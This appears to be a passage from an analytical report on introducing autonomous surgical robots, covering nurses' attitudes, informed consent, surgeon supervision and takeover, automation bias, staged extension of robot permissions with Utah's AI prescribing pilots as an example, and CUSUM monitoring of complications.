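Nurses generally welcome help but want to know what will happen to their work. *Robotic surgical nurses' perceptions of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports interviews with 13 robotic surgery nurses. They thought AI could make care easier and safer, but they feared it would overshadow their professional role and believed it could not replace human touch and empathy. They wanted continuing training and support from their hospitals. The interviews covered AI in general, so they do not show how nurses would react to a robotic scrub nurse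 at their operating table.

Experience with surgeon-controlled robots gives a better idea of the practical problems. In *Experiences of robotic surgery nurses regarding technostress*, Sınmaz, Kara and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 nurses in an Istanbul hospital. The nurses rated their trust in the robots at 7.8 out of 10 on average, but only four thought the hospital had defined their tasks correctly. One feared having to separate the robot's arms from the patient if the patient bled. Another found the work less satisfying because the robot pushed nursing into the background. The nurses asked for clear job descriptions, standardised training and practice on real cases, but also for robots with more automation.

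Some of the nurses said the robot made their work easier, while others said it required more attention, especially when setting up and finishing. *Impact of operating room technology on intra-operative nurses' workload and job satisfaction* compared types of gynaecological surgery in a Dutch academic hospital. Nurses there were most satisfied with open surgery, and robot-assisted surgery increased their workload and left them less involved. The SAGES committee members also recognised that robots require more of operating room staff.

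Nurses may find it easier to accept robots that fetch and carry. *The Robotic Circulating Nurse* describes a mobile robot that collects, opens and hands over sterile packages while staying in the non-sterile part of the room. Its developers report that users accepted it in a prototype trial. *Nurses’ Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient Care* notes that nurses are more likely to adopt a robot that clearly reduces physical work such as lifting and deliveries, but that complexity or unreliability can cancel out the benefit.

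Estimates of how many nurses fear for their jobs are unreliable. Ye and Huang (2025), in *Opinions and attitudes toward artificial intelligence among operating room nurses*, combined six studies and reported that 28% of nurses think robots with AI will replace them. That figure matches the average of two Turkish studies, one of 35 participants and the other of 43 children's nurses. In a Chinese survey of 378 nurses that Ye and Huang also included, 57% expected AI to replace nurses' work. Willingness to work with robots doesn't imply confidence in them. Of the 43 children's nurses, 58% would like to work with a robot nurse, but only 23% thought one could provide care safely.

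A hospital can address some of these concerns before the robot arrives. It can write down who loads the clips, who counts the instruments and who cleans the camera. It can give every team member the authority to stop the robot, and promise not to cut nursing posts during the trial. That promise would also protect patients, because nurses who expect to lose their jobs to the robot may be less willing to report how often they have to step in when it fails.

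### What patients need to know before they consent

Consent is valid only if the patient can decide, has enough information and is free to refuse. How much a hospital has to explain depends on what the robot does. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* argues that patients do not need a separate form for every background algorithm, but should know when AI meaningfully influences their treatment or brings uncertainties a reasonable patient would consider important. By that test, a hospital needs to say little about a robot that fetches sealed packages, but must always explain one that clips a duct. For a camera that moves by itself, a sentence or two should be enough.

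The law may require less than patients want. *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* argues that surgeons must disclose the use of AI when it carries out the surgery, but that surgeon-controlled robots such as da Vinci mostly fall below that threshold. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required disclosure when a patient interacts directly with an AI system, but this may not cover a robot operating on someone under anaesthetic. Italian law is clearer because it requires doctors to tell patients about any use of AI in their care.

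Wu and colleagues showed their patients a list of 18 topics and asked which they would need to know about. The answers suggest how specific the explanation should be:

| What to explain | Patients who wanted to know | Too vague | Specific enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which steps the robot does | 98% | "A robot will assist" | "The robot places the clips where the surgeon has marked" |
| Who is in control | 78% | "Under supervision" | "Your surgeon watches every clip and can stop the robot" |
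| What experience exists | 86% for the team's, 70% for the robot's | "The robot is fully tested" | "We have used it in 12 patients" |
| What happens on failure | 74% | "There are safeguards" | "Your surgeon removes the robot's instrument and finishes by hand" |
| The alternative | 74% | "You may refuse" | "The same surgeon can place the clips by hand" |

About a quarter of the patients did not ask about alternatives, but the surgeon should always describe them, because a patient who thinks the robot is the only option is not really choosing it. The answer about experience may put some people off. Patients in Nashville, for example, did not want to be among the first to have a robot operate on them. Colan and colleagues found that most autonomous surgical assistants have not got beyond pre-clinical development, so surgeons will have to tell early patients that they are among the first.

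### A draft explanation for a gallbladder patient

Suppose a hospital is running an early trial of a robot that places clips on structures the surgeon has marked. The surgeon might give the patient this explanation a few days before the operation. The figures about the robot are invented for this example.

> We recommend removing your gallbladder by keyhole surgery. You can choose whether a robot does one part of the operation. Your surgeon will find the small tube and the artery that lead to your gallbladder, and mark them on a screen. The robot will then move by itself to close them with clips. Your surgeon will watch, check every clip and do everything else by hand, including all the cutting. Your surgeon can stop the robot at any time. If it fails, your surgeon will take it out and finish by hand, which may add about ten minutes. The robot is new. We have used it in 12 patients, and your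 surgeon did five of those operations. Once, the surgeon stopped the robot because it was about to put a clip in the wrong place. None of the 12 patients had a serious injury, but 12 is too few for us to know how safe the robot is. The most serious risk is damage to the main bile duct, which may need another major operation. This happens in about 3 in 1,000 keyhole gallbladder operations without the robot. We do not know whether the robot makes it more or less likely, and we have not shown that the robot is better for patients. If you say no to the robot, the same surgeon will place the clips by hand, which is the usual method, and you will keep the same date. We would also like to use the video of your operation to improve the robot. You can say no to this and still choose either operation.

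The surgeon should then check that the patient has understood. Watkins and colleagues recommend asking patients to describe in their own words what the robot and the surgeon will do. A patient who replies that the robot will take out the gallbladder needs to hear the explanation again, even if they are happy to sign. The surgeon could also ask the patient what will happen if the robot stops or if the patient says no.

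Consent to this operation does not cover everything the robot might be able to do. If the surgeon finds severe inflammation and cannot identify the duct, the patient has not agreed to let the robot's software choose one. The patient cannot give new consent under anaesthetic, so the surgeon has to continue without the robot. The hospital also needs to rewrite the explanation whenever a software update lets the robot make new decisions, and to ask again any patients who agreed to the old version and are still waiting for surgery.

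## Supervising the robot and taking over

A surgeon who tells a patient "I can stop the robot at any time" is promising to notice a mistake and act before it does harm. Experiments in radiology suggest that people are poor at catching mistakes made by a machine they have learned to trust. Before the robot operates on any patient, the hospital should test how often its surgeons intervene in time.

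### Measuring calibration

Testers measure calibration by comparing when people rely on the robot with when the robot is right. People can go wrong in two ways. Wrong reliance means letting the robot continue when it is making a mistake, and needless takeover means stopping it when it is doing the job properly. Each needs its own rate:

wrong reliance rate = robot errors that the surgeon let through / all robot errors

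needless takeover rate = correct actions that the surgeon interrupted / all correct actions

Suppose a robot proposes 100 clips, 10 of them in the wrong place. One surgeon rejects those 10 and accepts the rest. Another accepts all 10 wrong clips and rejects 10 good ones. Both overrule the robot 10% of the time, but the first makes no mistakes, while the second has a wrong reliance rate of 100% and a needless takeover rate of 11%. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) similarly warns that few overrides may mean either that doctors accept everything or that the software is accurate.

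*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) uses a two-way measure of this kind, which Schemmer and colleagues developed for people who take advice from AI. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), the usual test is to change how trustworthy a tool is and measure how much people rely on it. For a gallbladder robot, testers could run simulated operations where the robot misplaces 1 clip in 50 when the view is clear and 1 in 5 when there is smoke. A surgeon with calibrated trust would check more closely in the smoke. A simulator suits this test because the testers know which clips were wrong.

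The same two rates apply when the robot decides to hand over control. In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025), a research version of the da Vinci robot pulled pieces of chicken and beef into a target shape. Five neural networks each predicted the next movement. In trials that went well, their disagreement usually fell sharply after the first step. If it did not, the robot asked a person to take over. Without help, the robot would have failed in 21 of 40 trials.

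| What the robot checked for disagreement | Failures it missed, out of 21 | Needless requests, out of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 2 | 4 |
| Position and rotation | 1 | 9 |

The stricter check caught one more failure but made five more needless requests. Thompson and colleagues point out that a needless request can cause a failure by distracting the person from something else. If a share *w* of needless requests caused a failure this way, the expected number of failures would be 2 + 4*w* with the less strict check and 1 + 9*w* with the stricter one. These totals are equal when *w* is 0.2, so the stricter check is better if fewer than one in five needless requests causes a failure.

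The thresholds did not always suit a new task. When the robot worked with a second arm that a person controlled, the position check triggered a request for help in seven of ten trials, although the robot needed help in only one. A hospital should therefore ask for both rates for each task.

### What questionnaires miss

Much research on trust only asks people how much they trust the machine, as *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out. Questionnaires are cheap and can reveal a team's worries, but their scores, like patients' willingness to accept a robot, cannot show whether trust matches reliability.

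Trust scores also respond to things that have little to do with reliability. In a small pilot study, *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026), people solved puzzles with a talking robot. One version of the robot offered encouragement and unrequested help, while the other mostly just answered questions. People trusted the first version more, although there was no reliable difference in how accurately they solved the puzzles. A larger experiment, *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), points the same way. Thirty people worked with a four-legged robot on construction-site tasks, and their trust fell sharply when it failed. A sad face and a spoken apology then restored 44% of the lost trust in a delivery task and 38% in an inspection task, although neither makes the robot more reliable.

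People's answers can also differ from their behaviour. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of research on trust in autonomous systems, describes an experiment in which feedback on performance raised people's reported trust without a matching change in their behaviour. A questionnaire is more useful for explaining a result, such as why one surgeon keeps overriding a camera robot that works well for everyone else.

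### The five steps of a takeover

To take over, a surgeon has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide to step in, gain control of the instruments and correct the problem. Each step takes time, and any of them can fail.

Surgeons can miss an injury even when they are looking for one. In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, surgeons watched videos of real bowel operations and recorded any injury they saw. Without AI, 84.6% of those with a specialist qualification recognised the injury. With an AI overlay that marked the anatomy, 70.4% did, although that difference could be due to chance. They were only watching, so a surgeon who is also holding an instrument might well miss more.

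Supervisors need anatomical knowledge to understand what a surgical robot is doing, and some lack it. *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* tested trainee surgeons on two gallbladder landmarks. Without AI help, trainees correctly identified one landmark 64% of the time and the other 62%, although a typical participant had experience of more than 60 gallbladder removals. Such a trainee could watch a robot closely and still not realise that it was dissecting in the wrong place.

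Experience can also make people slower to step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Novices intervened earliest. People who knew more about robots gave it longer to recover on its own, which is sensible when the robot is only stuck. Surgeons could learn the same patience from watching SRT-H, the experimental gallbladder robot that corrected itself about six times per operation, and that would be dangerous if its next error were a mistaken cut.

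To take over, the surgeon may have to put down another instrument, move to the console and match the hand controls to the position of the robot's arms. The surgeon then has to correct the problem from wherever the robot left off, perhaps with tissue under tension.

The times in this table are invented, to show how the steps add up:

| Step | Time | Bleeding artery | Clip on the wrong duct |
|---|---|---|---|
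| Notice | 2 seconds | Blood appears on the screen | The picture may look normal |
| Understand | 3 seconds | Find where the blood is coming from | Realise which duct it is |
| Decide | 1 second | Usually obvious | Tempting to wait and see |
| Gain control | 4 seconds | Necessary, because the artery bleeds even if the robot stops | Not urgent, if the surgeon can stop the robot before it cuts |
| Correct | 10 seconds | Grip or clip the artery | Remove the clip and check the duct |

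If the artery loses 100 millilitres a minute, the patient loses about 33 millilitres of roughly five litres of blood during a 20-second takeover. That loss is harmless in itself, so the surgeon has time to act, but the accumulating blood can hide the artery and make the last step much longer.

A clip applier closes too quickly for anyone to intervene, but surgeons can sometimes remove a clip, so it is more important to stop the robot before it cuts. With the times above, the surgeon needs six seconds to decide to press the stop button. If the robot cuts five seconds after clipping, even an attentive surgeon is too late. Making the robot wait for approval removes the time limit, but the surgeon still has to recognise the wrong duct.

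The kidney robot that Kilmer and colleagues built gives its supervisor only about three seconds to stop a stray cut, so it would also be too fast for this surgeon. A hospital can measure how quickly its own surgeons take over by staging faults on a phantom. It should look at the slowest takeovers as well as the average, because the slowest are most likely to harm a patient.

### A better robot with a less attentive supervisor

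The number of errors that reach patients depends on both the robot and the supervisor:

uncaught errors = operations × robot's error rate × share of errors that the supervisor misses

Making a robot more reliable can let more errors reach patients if its supervisor becomes less attentive as a result. In an invented example, a robot errs in 20 of 1,000 operations and the supervisor catches 90% of the errors, so 2 reach patients. The manufacturer then improves the robot so that it errs in only 5. The supervisor, now used to a robot that works, pays less attention and catches only 50%, so 2.5 reach patients. For fewer errors to reach patients than before, the supervisor would have to catch more than 60%.

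Attention could plausibly fall this far because errors have become so rare. A surgeon who performs 100 of these operations a year would see the old robot err about twice a year and the new one about once every two years. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. If the manufacturer has fixed the obvious ones, such as clips that miss the duct, a higher proportion of the rest will be clips placed neatly on the wrong duct. A supervisor who is as attentive as before would then catch a smaller share of the errors.

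The old robot is still not preferable in general, since without a supervisor it would let through 20 errors and the new one 5. But combining the new robot's error rate with the old supervisor's catch rate is dangerous, because it predicts only 0.5 uncaught errors, a fifth of the true figure in the example. A hospital should therefore measure the catch rate again after a major improvement, using staged errors because real ones would take years to accumulate.

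### Automation bias

Hashimoto and colleagues warn that surgeons may passively accept a wrong recommendation from AI. The best measurements of this tendency come from radiology. Dratsch and colleagues, whose experiment Sánchez reviews, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment shows that experts are susceptible, but not how often they would be misled at work, because real systems err far less often and no patient depended on the answers.

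General teaching about AI may not stop doctors from being misled by its mistakes. Qazi and colleagues gave AI suggestions to 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. For one group, they planted serious mistakes in the suggestions for half of the cases, and that group reasoned less accurately than the other. The study had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the effect.

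Surgeons also tend to accept AI answers too readily. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study in which senior heart surgeons rated AI answers to 15 complex written cases and could revise their ratings after seeing expert answers. They changed 7.57% of the ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% the other way, so their first judgements were too generous about three times as often as too harsh, even without the pressure of an operation.

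Other experiments found that AI helps surgeons. In *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, software that marked the anatomy led surgeons to choose fewer unsafe incision lines for stomach surgery and find an important artery much faster. The trainees in the gallbladder study also chose safer places to start dissecting with AI help.

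The results are compatible because the effect of advice depends on whether it is correct. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* measured this in people interpreting X-rays. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8, or by 9.6 among students. On those figures, the feedback would improve average accuracy unless it were wrong in more than about three-quarters of cases. But a surgeon could identify more of the easy ducts correctly, misidentify a few more of the deceptive ones, and injure more patients despite a better overall score. Hospitals therefore need separate results for cases in which the software was wrong.

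No one in these experiments supervised a robot that acted by itself. A robot's visible movement might alert a surgeon to a mistake that they would overlook in a written suggestion. But the surgeon may have only seconds to catch it, while a radiologist can keep looking at a mammogram.

### Losing attention and skill

People may also stop looking for problems that the machine does not flag. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British specialists read 60 breast X-rays with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The specialists may have taken the lack of a prompt as reassurance, and a surgeon could do the same when a robot gives no warning.

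There is little direct evidence that surgeons lose awareness when they work with robots. *The digital scalpel* argues from experience with autopilots that surgeons who rely heavily on AI will notice fewer of its errors, but pilots usually have more time to react than surgeons do. Some of the robots that Colan and colleagues reviewed, including one that suctioned blood, reduced surgeons' mental workload. Surgeons can spend the attention this frees on the wound, the robot or a conversation, so a lower workload score does not show that they are supervising the robot better.

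Studies of lost skill mostly concern colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths called polyps in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland before and after their clinics introduced software that marks possible polyps. When working without the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% after. Differences in the patients or the season may explain part of the drop, because the study compared three months before with three months after.

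Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. The less experienced doctors found polyps of at least five millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after. After the team adjusted for differences between patients, the rates before and after were about the same. The experienced doctors' results barely changed. Early training with such software may help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better results from trainees who learned with it, though they studied only six doctors.

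Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore be temporary. The Polish doctors were more like a surgeon who uses a robot most days and occasionally has to work by hand.

Colonoscopy tests how well doctors spot abnormalities, and their skill at placing clips may fade faster or slower. If a robot placed the clips in 95 of a surgeon's 100 operations a year, the surgeon would clip by hand in only five, many of them on inflamed or unusual gallbladders that the robot could not manage. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* recommends testing whether trainees still perform well once AI guidance is removed. Hospitals could also reserve some routine operations for surgeons to clip by hand, though nobody yet knows how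 many would be enough to maintain their skill.

### Trust within the surgical team

Surgeons who are used to robots that copy their hand movements may bring unhelpful habits to robots that make their own decisions. *Human-robot collaboration in surgery at the nexus of knowledge, agency, and ownership* (2025) reports interviews with eleven healthcare professionals in various surgical roles. They trusted the technology but kept their distance from it to preserve human authority. The study describes "avatarization", in which people see the robot as an extension of themselves, and "strategic ignorance", in which they avoid learning how it works.

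Both attitudes are reasonable with da Vinci, because the surgeon chooses every movement and does not need to understand the motors. They are riskier with a robot that chooses the duct. A surgeon who feels that the robot's movement is their own may not think to question it. A surgeon who has avoided learning how the software recognises a duct will not know that blood or an unusual artery could make it misidentify one. Eleven interviews can show that some surgeons hold these attitudes, but not how common they are.

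Researchers at King's College London set out to study trust within the whole surgical team. They treat trust as something people build together during the work. According to the Health Research Authority's *Trustworthy Human-Robot Teams Version 1*, they planned to observe and film robot-assisted operations and run simulated exercises with surgeons, assistants, scrub nurses, anaesthetists and trainees. Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Trustworthy Human-Robot Teams* lists only one paper from the wider project, which is about a robot that disinfects with ultraviolet light and has no findings on surgical teams. King's College London's *Robot-assisted surgery* describes the surgical work as ongoing.

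With a console robot, the person who notices a problem may not be able to fix it. A scrub nurse might see a robot arm pressing on the patient while the surgeon is looking into the console. The nurse then has to press a stop button or take the extra step of telling the surgeon. The nurse and the surgeon may also each assume that the other is watching.

Sometimes another person is watching too. The vendor of Mako, a robot for joint replacement, requires a specialist for operations with it. *The Invisible Work of Robotic Surgery* (Vermeulen, Caldwell and colleagues, 2026) describes how much coordination this specialist does, often unseen. If the specialist is usually the first to spot a problem, a takeover test that includes them will overestimate how well the team copes without them.

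### Remedies and their evidence

Having the robot show how confident it is may not help. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* found little evidence in earlier research that making AI more transparent improves trust, and *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that a probability with two decimal places may look more certain than the data justify. It seems better for the robot to ask for help when its confidence is low. In the experiment by Thompson and colleagues, this reduced failures from 21 to 2 in 40 trials. However, a surgeon used to such requests may relax when none comes, even though the robot also makes no request when it is confident but wrong.

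If the robot announces its next action, the surgeon can object before it moves. The announcement has to include the choice that might be wrong. SRT-H's phrase "left tube" gives the tube's position, which doesn't help a surgeon judge whether it is the cystic duct. Highlighting the tube on the screen and naming it as the cystic duct would be more useful. Researchers still need to test whether announcements help surgeons catch more errors, and surgeons could start to ignore frequent ones.

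Approval at set points has better support from experiments on operating robots. The supervisor of the kidney robot rejected about one plan in five before the arm moved, though some of those plans may have been harmless. But people can approve without looking. If a robot asked for 20 approvals per operation and one proposal in 1,000 were wrong, the surgeon would see a wrong proposal about once every 50 operations on average. It is better for the robot to ask only before clips, cuts and other steps that are hard to undo. The surgeon could also mark the duct before seeing the robot's choice, and the robot would stop if the two disagreed. Sánchez suggests a similar order for doctors making a diagnosis, but nobody has tested how well it works.

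Training with simulated failures lets surgeons experience errors that they might otherwise meet once every two years. It also lets the hospital measure how often they trust the robot too much or too little. Surgeons who expect the simulator to fail will be unusually alert, so most runs should have no failures. This training is more promising than a general course on AI, but researchers still have to show that it improves takeovers in real operations.

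Naming a supervisor taklittle effort and prevents staff from using the excuse that someone else was watching. Evidence from operating rooms is lacking, so the case for naming one rests mainly on common sense. The supervisor needs the authority to stop the robot and the knowledge to recognise a wrong duct, and should have no competing task during the critical steps. A scrub nurse who is loading clips therefore cannot fill the role. The vendor's specialist should not do it alone either, because the vendor has an interest in the robot finishing the operation.

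### Should a person always watch?

The case for constant human oversight is strongest for robots that cut tissue, because their failure rates are uncertain, their mistakes may be permanent, and people have caught many errors in the experiments so far. A surgeon can also notice problems that the robot's designers never considered, such as a patient slipping on the table.

Critics reply that a human supervisor may give false reassurance and even make decisions worse. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and the model alone 92%. The doctors with access failed to use the better answers available to them. In another trial, software screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking each result. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7%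 of people without the disease. Continuous supervision also occupies skilled staff, which defeats the purpose of a robot bought to relieve a staff shortage.

These examples do not transfer easily to surgery, because a doctor can repeat an eye test or revise a diagnosis, but a surgeon cannot undo a cut to a duct. People and AI can also work well together. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two people. Sánchez suggests that the combination helps when the doctor can easily check the machine's output, for instance by looking at a marked spot. The trials did not test this explanation, but if it is right, oversight would be a good safeguard for a camera robot and a weak one for a robot choosing between two ducts that look alike.

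Hospitals should therefore match oversight to the task, rather than require someone to watch every robot constantly. A nurse who reads the label on each item a supply robot delivers does not need to follow the robot down the corridor. For clipping and cutting, a surgeon should be present and approve each step that is hard to undo. When the anatomy is unclear, the surgeon should also have an X-ray of the bile ducts as a second check.

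Even an inattentive supervisor may prevent more errors than they cause. In the invented example, the supervisor who caught only half of the better robot's errors stopped 2.5 of them in 1,000 operations. Suppose this supervisor also took over needlessly in 50 of those operations, and 1% of those takeovers caused an error. That would add 0.5 errors, so supervision would prevent two errors overall. It would cause more errors than it prevented only if more than 5% of the needless takeovers caused an error.

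## Monitoring results, assigning responsibility and extending autonomy

Once a robot works well in the operating room, surgeons and managers will want it to do more. A hospital should extend the robot's permissions one task at a time, and write down beforehand what evidence it needs for each extension and what would lead it to reverse one.

### From holding the camera to clipping the duct

Each new permission needs evidence about the new task. A record of moving the camera well in 1,000 gallbladder removals shows that a robot's arm is reliable and that staff can set it up, but not that the robot can recognise the cystic duct.

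For a gallbladder robot, the steps might look like this:

| Permission | Evidence needed first | Grounds for going back |
|---|---|---|
| Move the camera | Phantom tests with smoke and a dirty lens | The camera moves during a cut |
| Hold tissue out of the way | Force measurements in live animals | The robot tears tissue, or surgeons often have to release its grip |
| Clip what the surgeon has marked, with approval for each clip | Tracking tests on moving, bleeding tissue; takeover tests with the hospital's own surgeons | A clip lands off the mark, or complications rise |
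| Propose which duct to clip, after the surgeon has marked one | A silent comparison with surgeons' choices, including inflamed gallbladders and unusual ducts | The software confidently proposes the main bile duct |
| Choose and clip without approval | An error rate that would be acceptable with no supervisor; no robot has shown this | The hospital should not grant this permission yet |

In a silent comparison, the software records which duct it would select during an ordinary operation but does not show the surgeon its choice. The hospital can collect this evidence while the robot is still doing an easier task, without exposing patients to the software's mistakes.

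Sending a robot back usually means moving it up one row in the table, not removing it. For example, a robot that proposes the wrong duct can still clip where the surgeon marks. Changes such as a new endoscope, a software update or the departure of the surgeons who trained with the robot should send it back even if nothing has gone wrong. It can regain the permission once it passes the relevant tests again.

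The hospital also has to decide who can withdraw a permission. The surgeon who championed the robot and the manager who bought it both have reasons to wait for more data before withdrawing it, so someone with no stake in the purchase should be able to suspend it.

### How trainee surgeons gain independence

Surgical training works similarly. A trainee might start by holding the camera, later free the gallbladder from the liver, and only then dissect around the duct. The trainer gives advice and points at the screen, takes over if that fails, and often hands control back once the difficult part is done. Trainers who trust a trainee less tend to step in sooner.

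Trainers also know that experience with one operation does not count fully towards another. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that surgeons need 150 to 250 operations to become proficient at robotic prostate removal and about 91 to master robotic hysterectomy. Hospitals should be equally reluctant to require the same number of operations for every task a robot might take over.

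The comparison with a trainee fails in several ways. A trainee who can identify the cystic duct does not lose that skill overnight, but a manufacturer can replace a robot's software in that time. The robot's record then covers only the old version. The new version may well be better, but the hospital cannot know until it has repeated its own tests, even if the update follows a plan that the regulator approved.

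Trainees also improve with practice. *Development of a Charting Method to Monitor the Individual Performance of Surgeons* describes a chart that compares the performance of early-career surgeons with what is expected at their level of experience. One surgeon's operating times looked acceptable on a standard chart but set off four alarms on this one. A robot whose software stays the same does not learn from its operations, so a hospital should not excuse early errors as part of a learning curve unless the staff made them.

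A robot is easier to assess than a trainee in one respect, because many hospitals can use the same version at once. If 30 hospitals each used it in 100 operations a year, they would collect 3,000 results in a year, while one surgeon operating at the same rate would need 30 years. This works only if the hospitals share their results and operate on similar patients.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

A pilot in Utah is a current example of staged oversight outside surgery. It began in October 2026, runs for one year, and lets AI from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to adults. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments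 and does not treat severe acne, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

The company describes the last stage differently. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, reports that a physician will review 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the AI refers to a physician. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

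Several features of the pilot would suit a hospital. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* expects companies to publish the results that led to each change of stage, and to compare how often the AI and physicians disagree with how often physicians disagree with each other. Surgeons disagree about ducts too, so a hospital running a silent comparison should have two surgeons mark each recording independently. If the surgeons disagree in 3% of cases, a robot that disagrees with one of them in 4% looks much better than it would without that comparison. The hospital would still have to examine the cases where the robot differed, because one of them might involve a main bile duct.

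Utah's earlier pilot, in which AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, shows why it matters who can stop a trial. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the state refused because a physician was still approving every renewal. That reason was reasonable at that stage, but it would not have applied once the AI was issuing renewals by itself. The board's role is only advisory, so it could not stop the pilot. A hospital safety committee that can only advise may also be unable to stop a trial.

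Permissions may also grow faster than anyone intended. The health law professor Michelle Mello, quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, warns that people approve one use of AI and soon end up with far more than they expected.

### Why surgery cannot rely on later review

Reviewing a surgical robot's operations afterwards can protect the next patient, but it comes too late to prevent an injury the robot has already caused, such as cutting the main bile duct. Later review can still help the same patient when the error is easy to reverse. For example, if a physician discovers that an AI prescribed the wrong acne cream days earlier, the patient can stop using it.

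Utah's conditions for advancing would also be too weak for surgery. At 95% agreement, a robot could differ from the surgeon about the duct in one operation in 20. A requirement of no serious adverse events in 100 patients could easily miss an increase in a rare injury. A robot that doubled the rate of major bile duct injury from 3 to 6 in 1,000 would have a 55% chance of completing 100 operations without one.

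Hospitals can still review decisions afterwards if people can correct them in time. After 100 closely watched operations, for example, a hospital might check camera movements from a sample of recordings. But a surgeon should keep approving each clip and cut beforehand, however many have gone well.

### Detecting a rise in complications

A hospital that calculates its complication rate once a year may respond very late. In German hospitals' quality reporting, up to a year and a half could pass between an event and any intervention, according to Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is faster because staff update it after every operation:

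S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + w)

S(t) is the score after operation *t*, and *w* is a weight that depends on the result. Suppose a complication rate of 2% is acceptable and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 4%. The weights are then:

- after a complication, w = ln(0.04 / 0.02) = +0.69
- after a clean case, w = ln(0.96 / 0.98) = −0.02

The weights differ so much because a complication is twice as likely at a 4% complication rate as at a 2% rate, while a clean case is almost equally likely at both. About 34 clean cases offset the evidence from one complication.

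The "max" stops the score from falling below zero. Without it, 500 clean cases would take the score to about −10, and the robot could then cause 14 complications in a row with the score still below zero. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, describe this build-up of credit as a weakness of another popular chart. The build-up would be especially dangerous when monitoring a robot, because a long good record could hide the effects of a bad software update.

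Here is a short invented sequence, with an alarm threshold of 2.2:

| Operations | Result | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 clean cases | None, because the score cannot fall below 0 | 0 |
| 11 | Complication | +0.69 | 0.69 |
| 12–21 | 10 clean cases | −0.20 | 0.49 |
| 22 | Complication | +0.69 | 1.18 |
| 23–27 | 5 clean cases | −0.10 | 1.08 |
| 28 | Complication | +0.69 | 1.77 |
| 29–38 | 10 clean cases | −0.20 | 1.57 |
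| 39 | Complication | +0.69 | 2.26: alarm |

A lower threshold would detect a problem sooner but produce more false alarms, and staff who investigate too many of those may stop taking them seriously. With a threshold of 2.2, a robot with a true rate of 2% would set off a false alarm about once every 1,300 operations on average, while a robot with a rate of 4% would set off an alarm after about 200. Steiner and Woodall use thresholds of 1.7 for an expected rate of 1% and 2.9 for 5%, also with about 1,300 patients between false alarms. Hubig and colleagues prefer to simulate many runs at the acceptable rate and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, such as 5%, cross it.

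Even with this chart, a hospital that performs 100 of these operations a year would take about two years to detect the doubled rate. About eight patients would have complications in that time, four more than at the acceptable rate. Hubig and colleagues likewise found that charts for small hospitals usually failed to detect a real deterioration within a year. Hospitals using the same software version should therefore pool their results. They can also chart more common events, such as clips that the surgeon rejects. Major bile duct injuries are too rare to chart, so a single one should be enough to suspend the permission and start an investigation.

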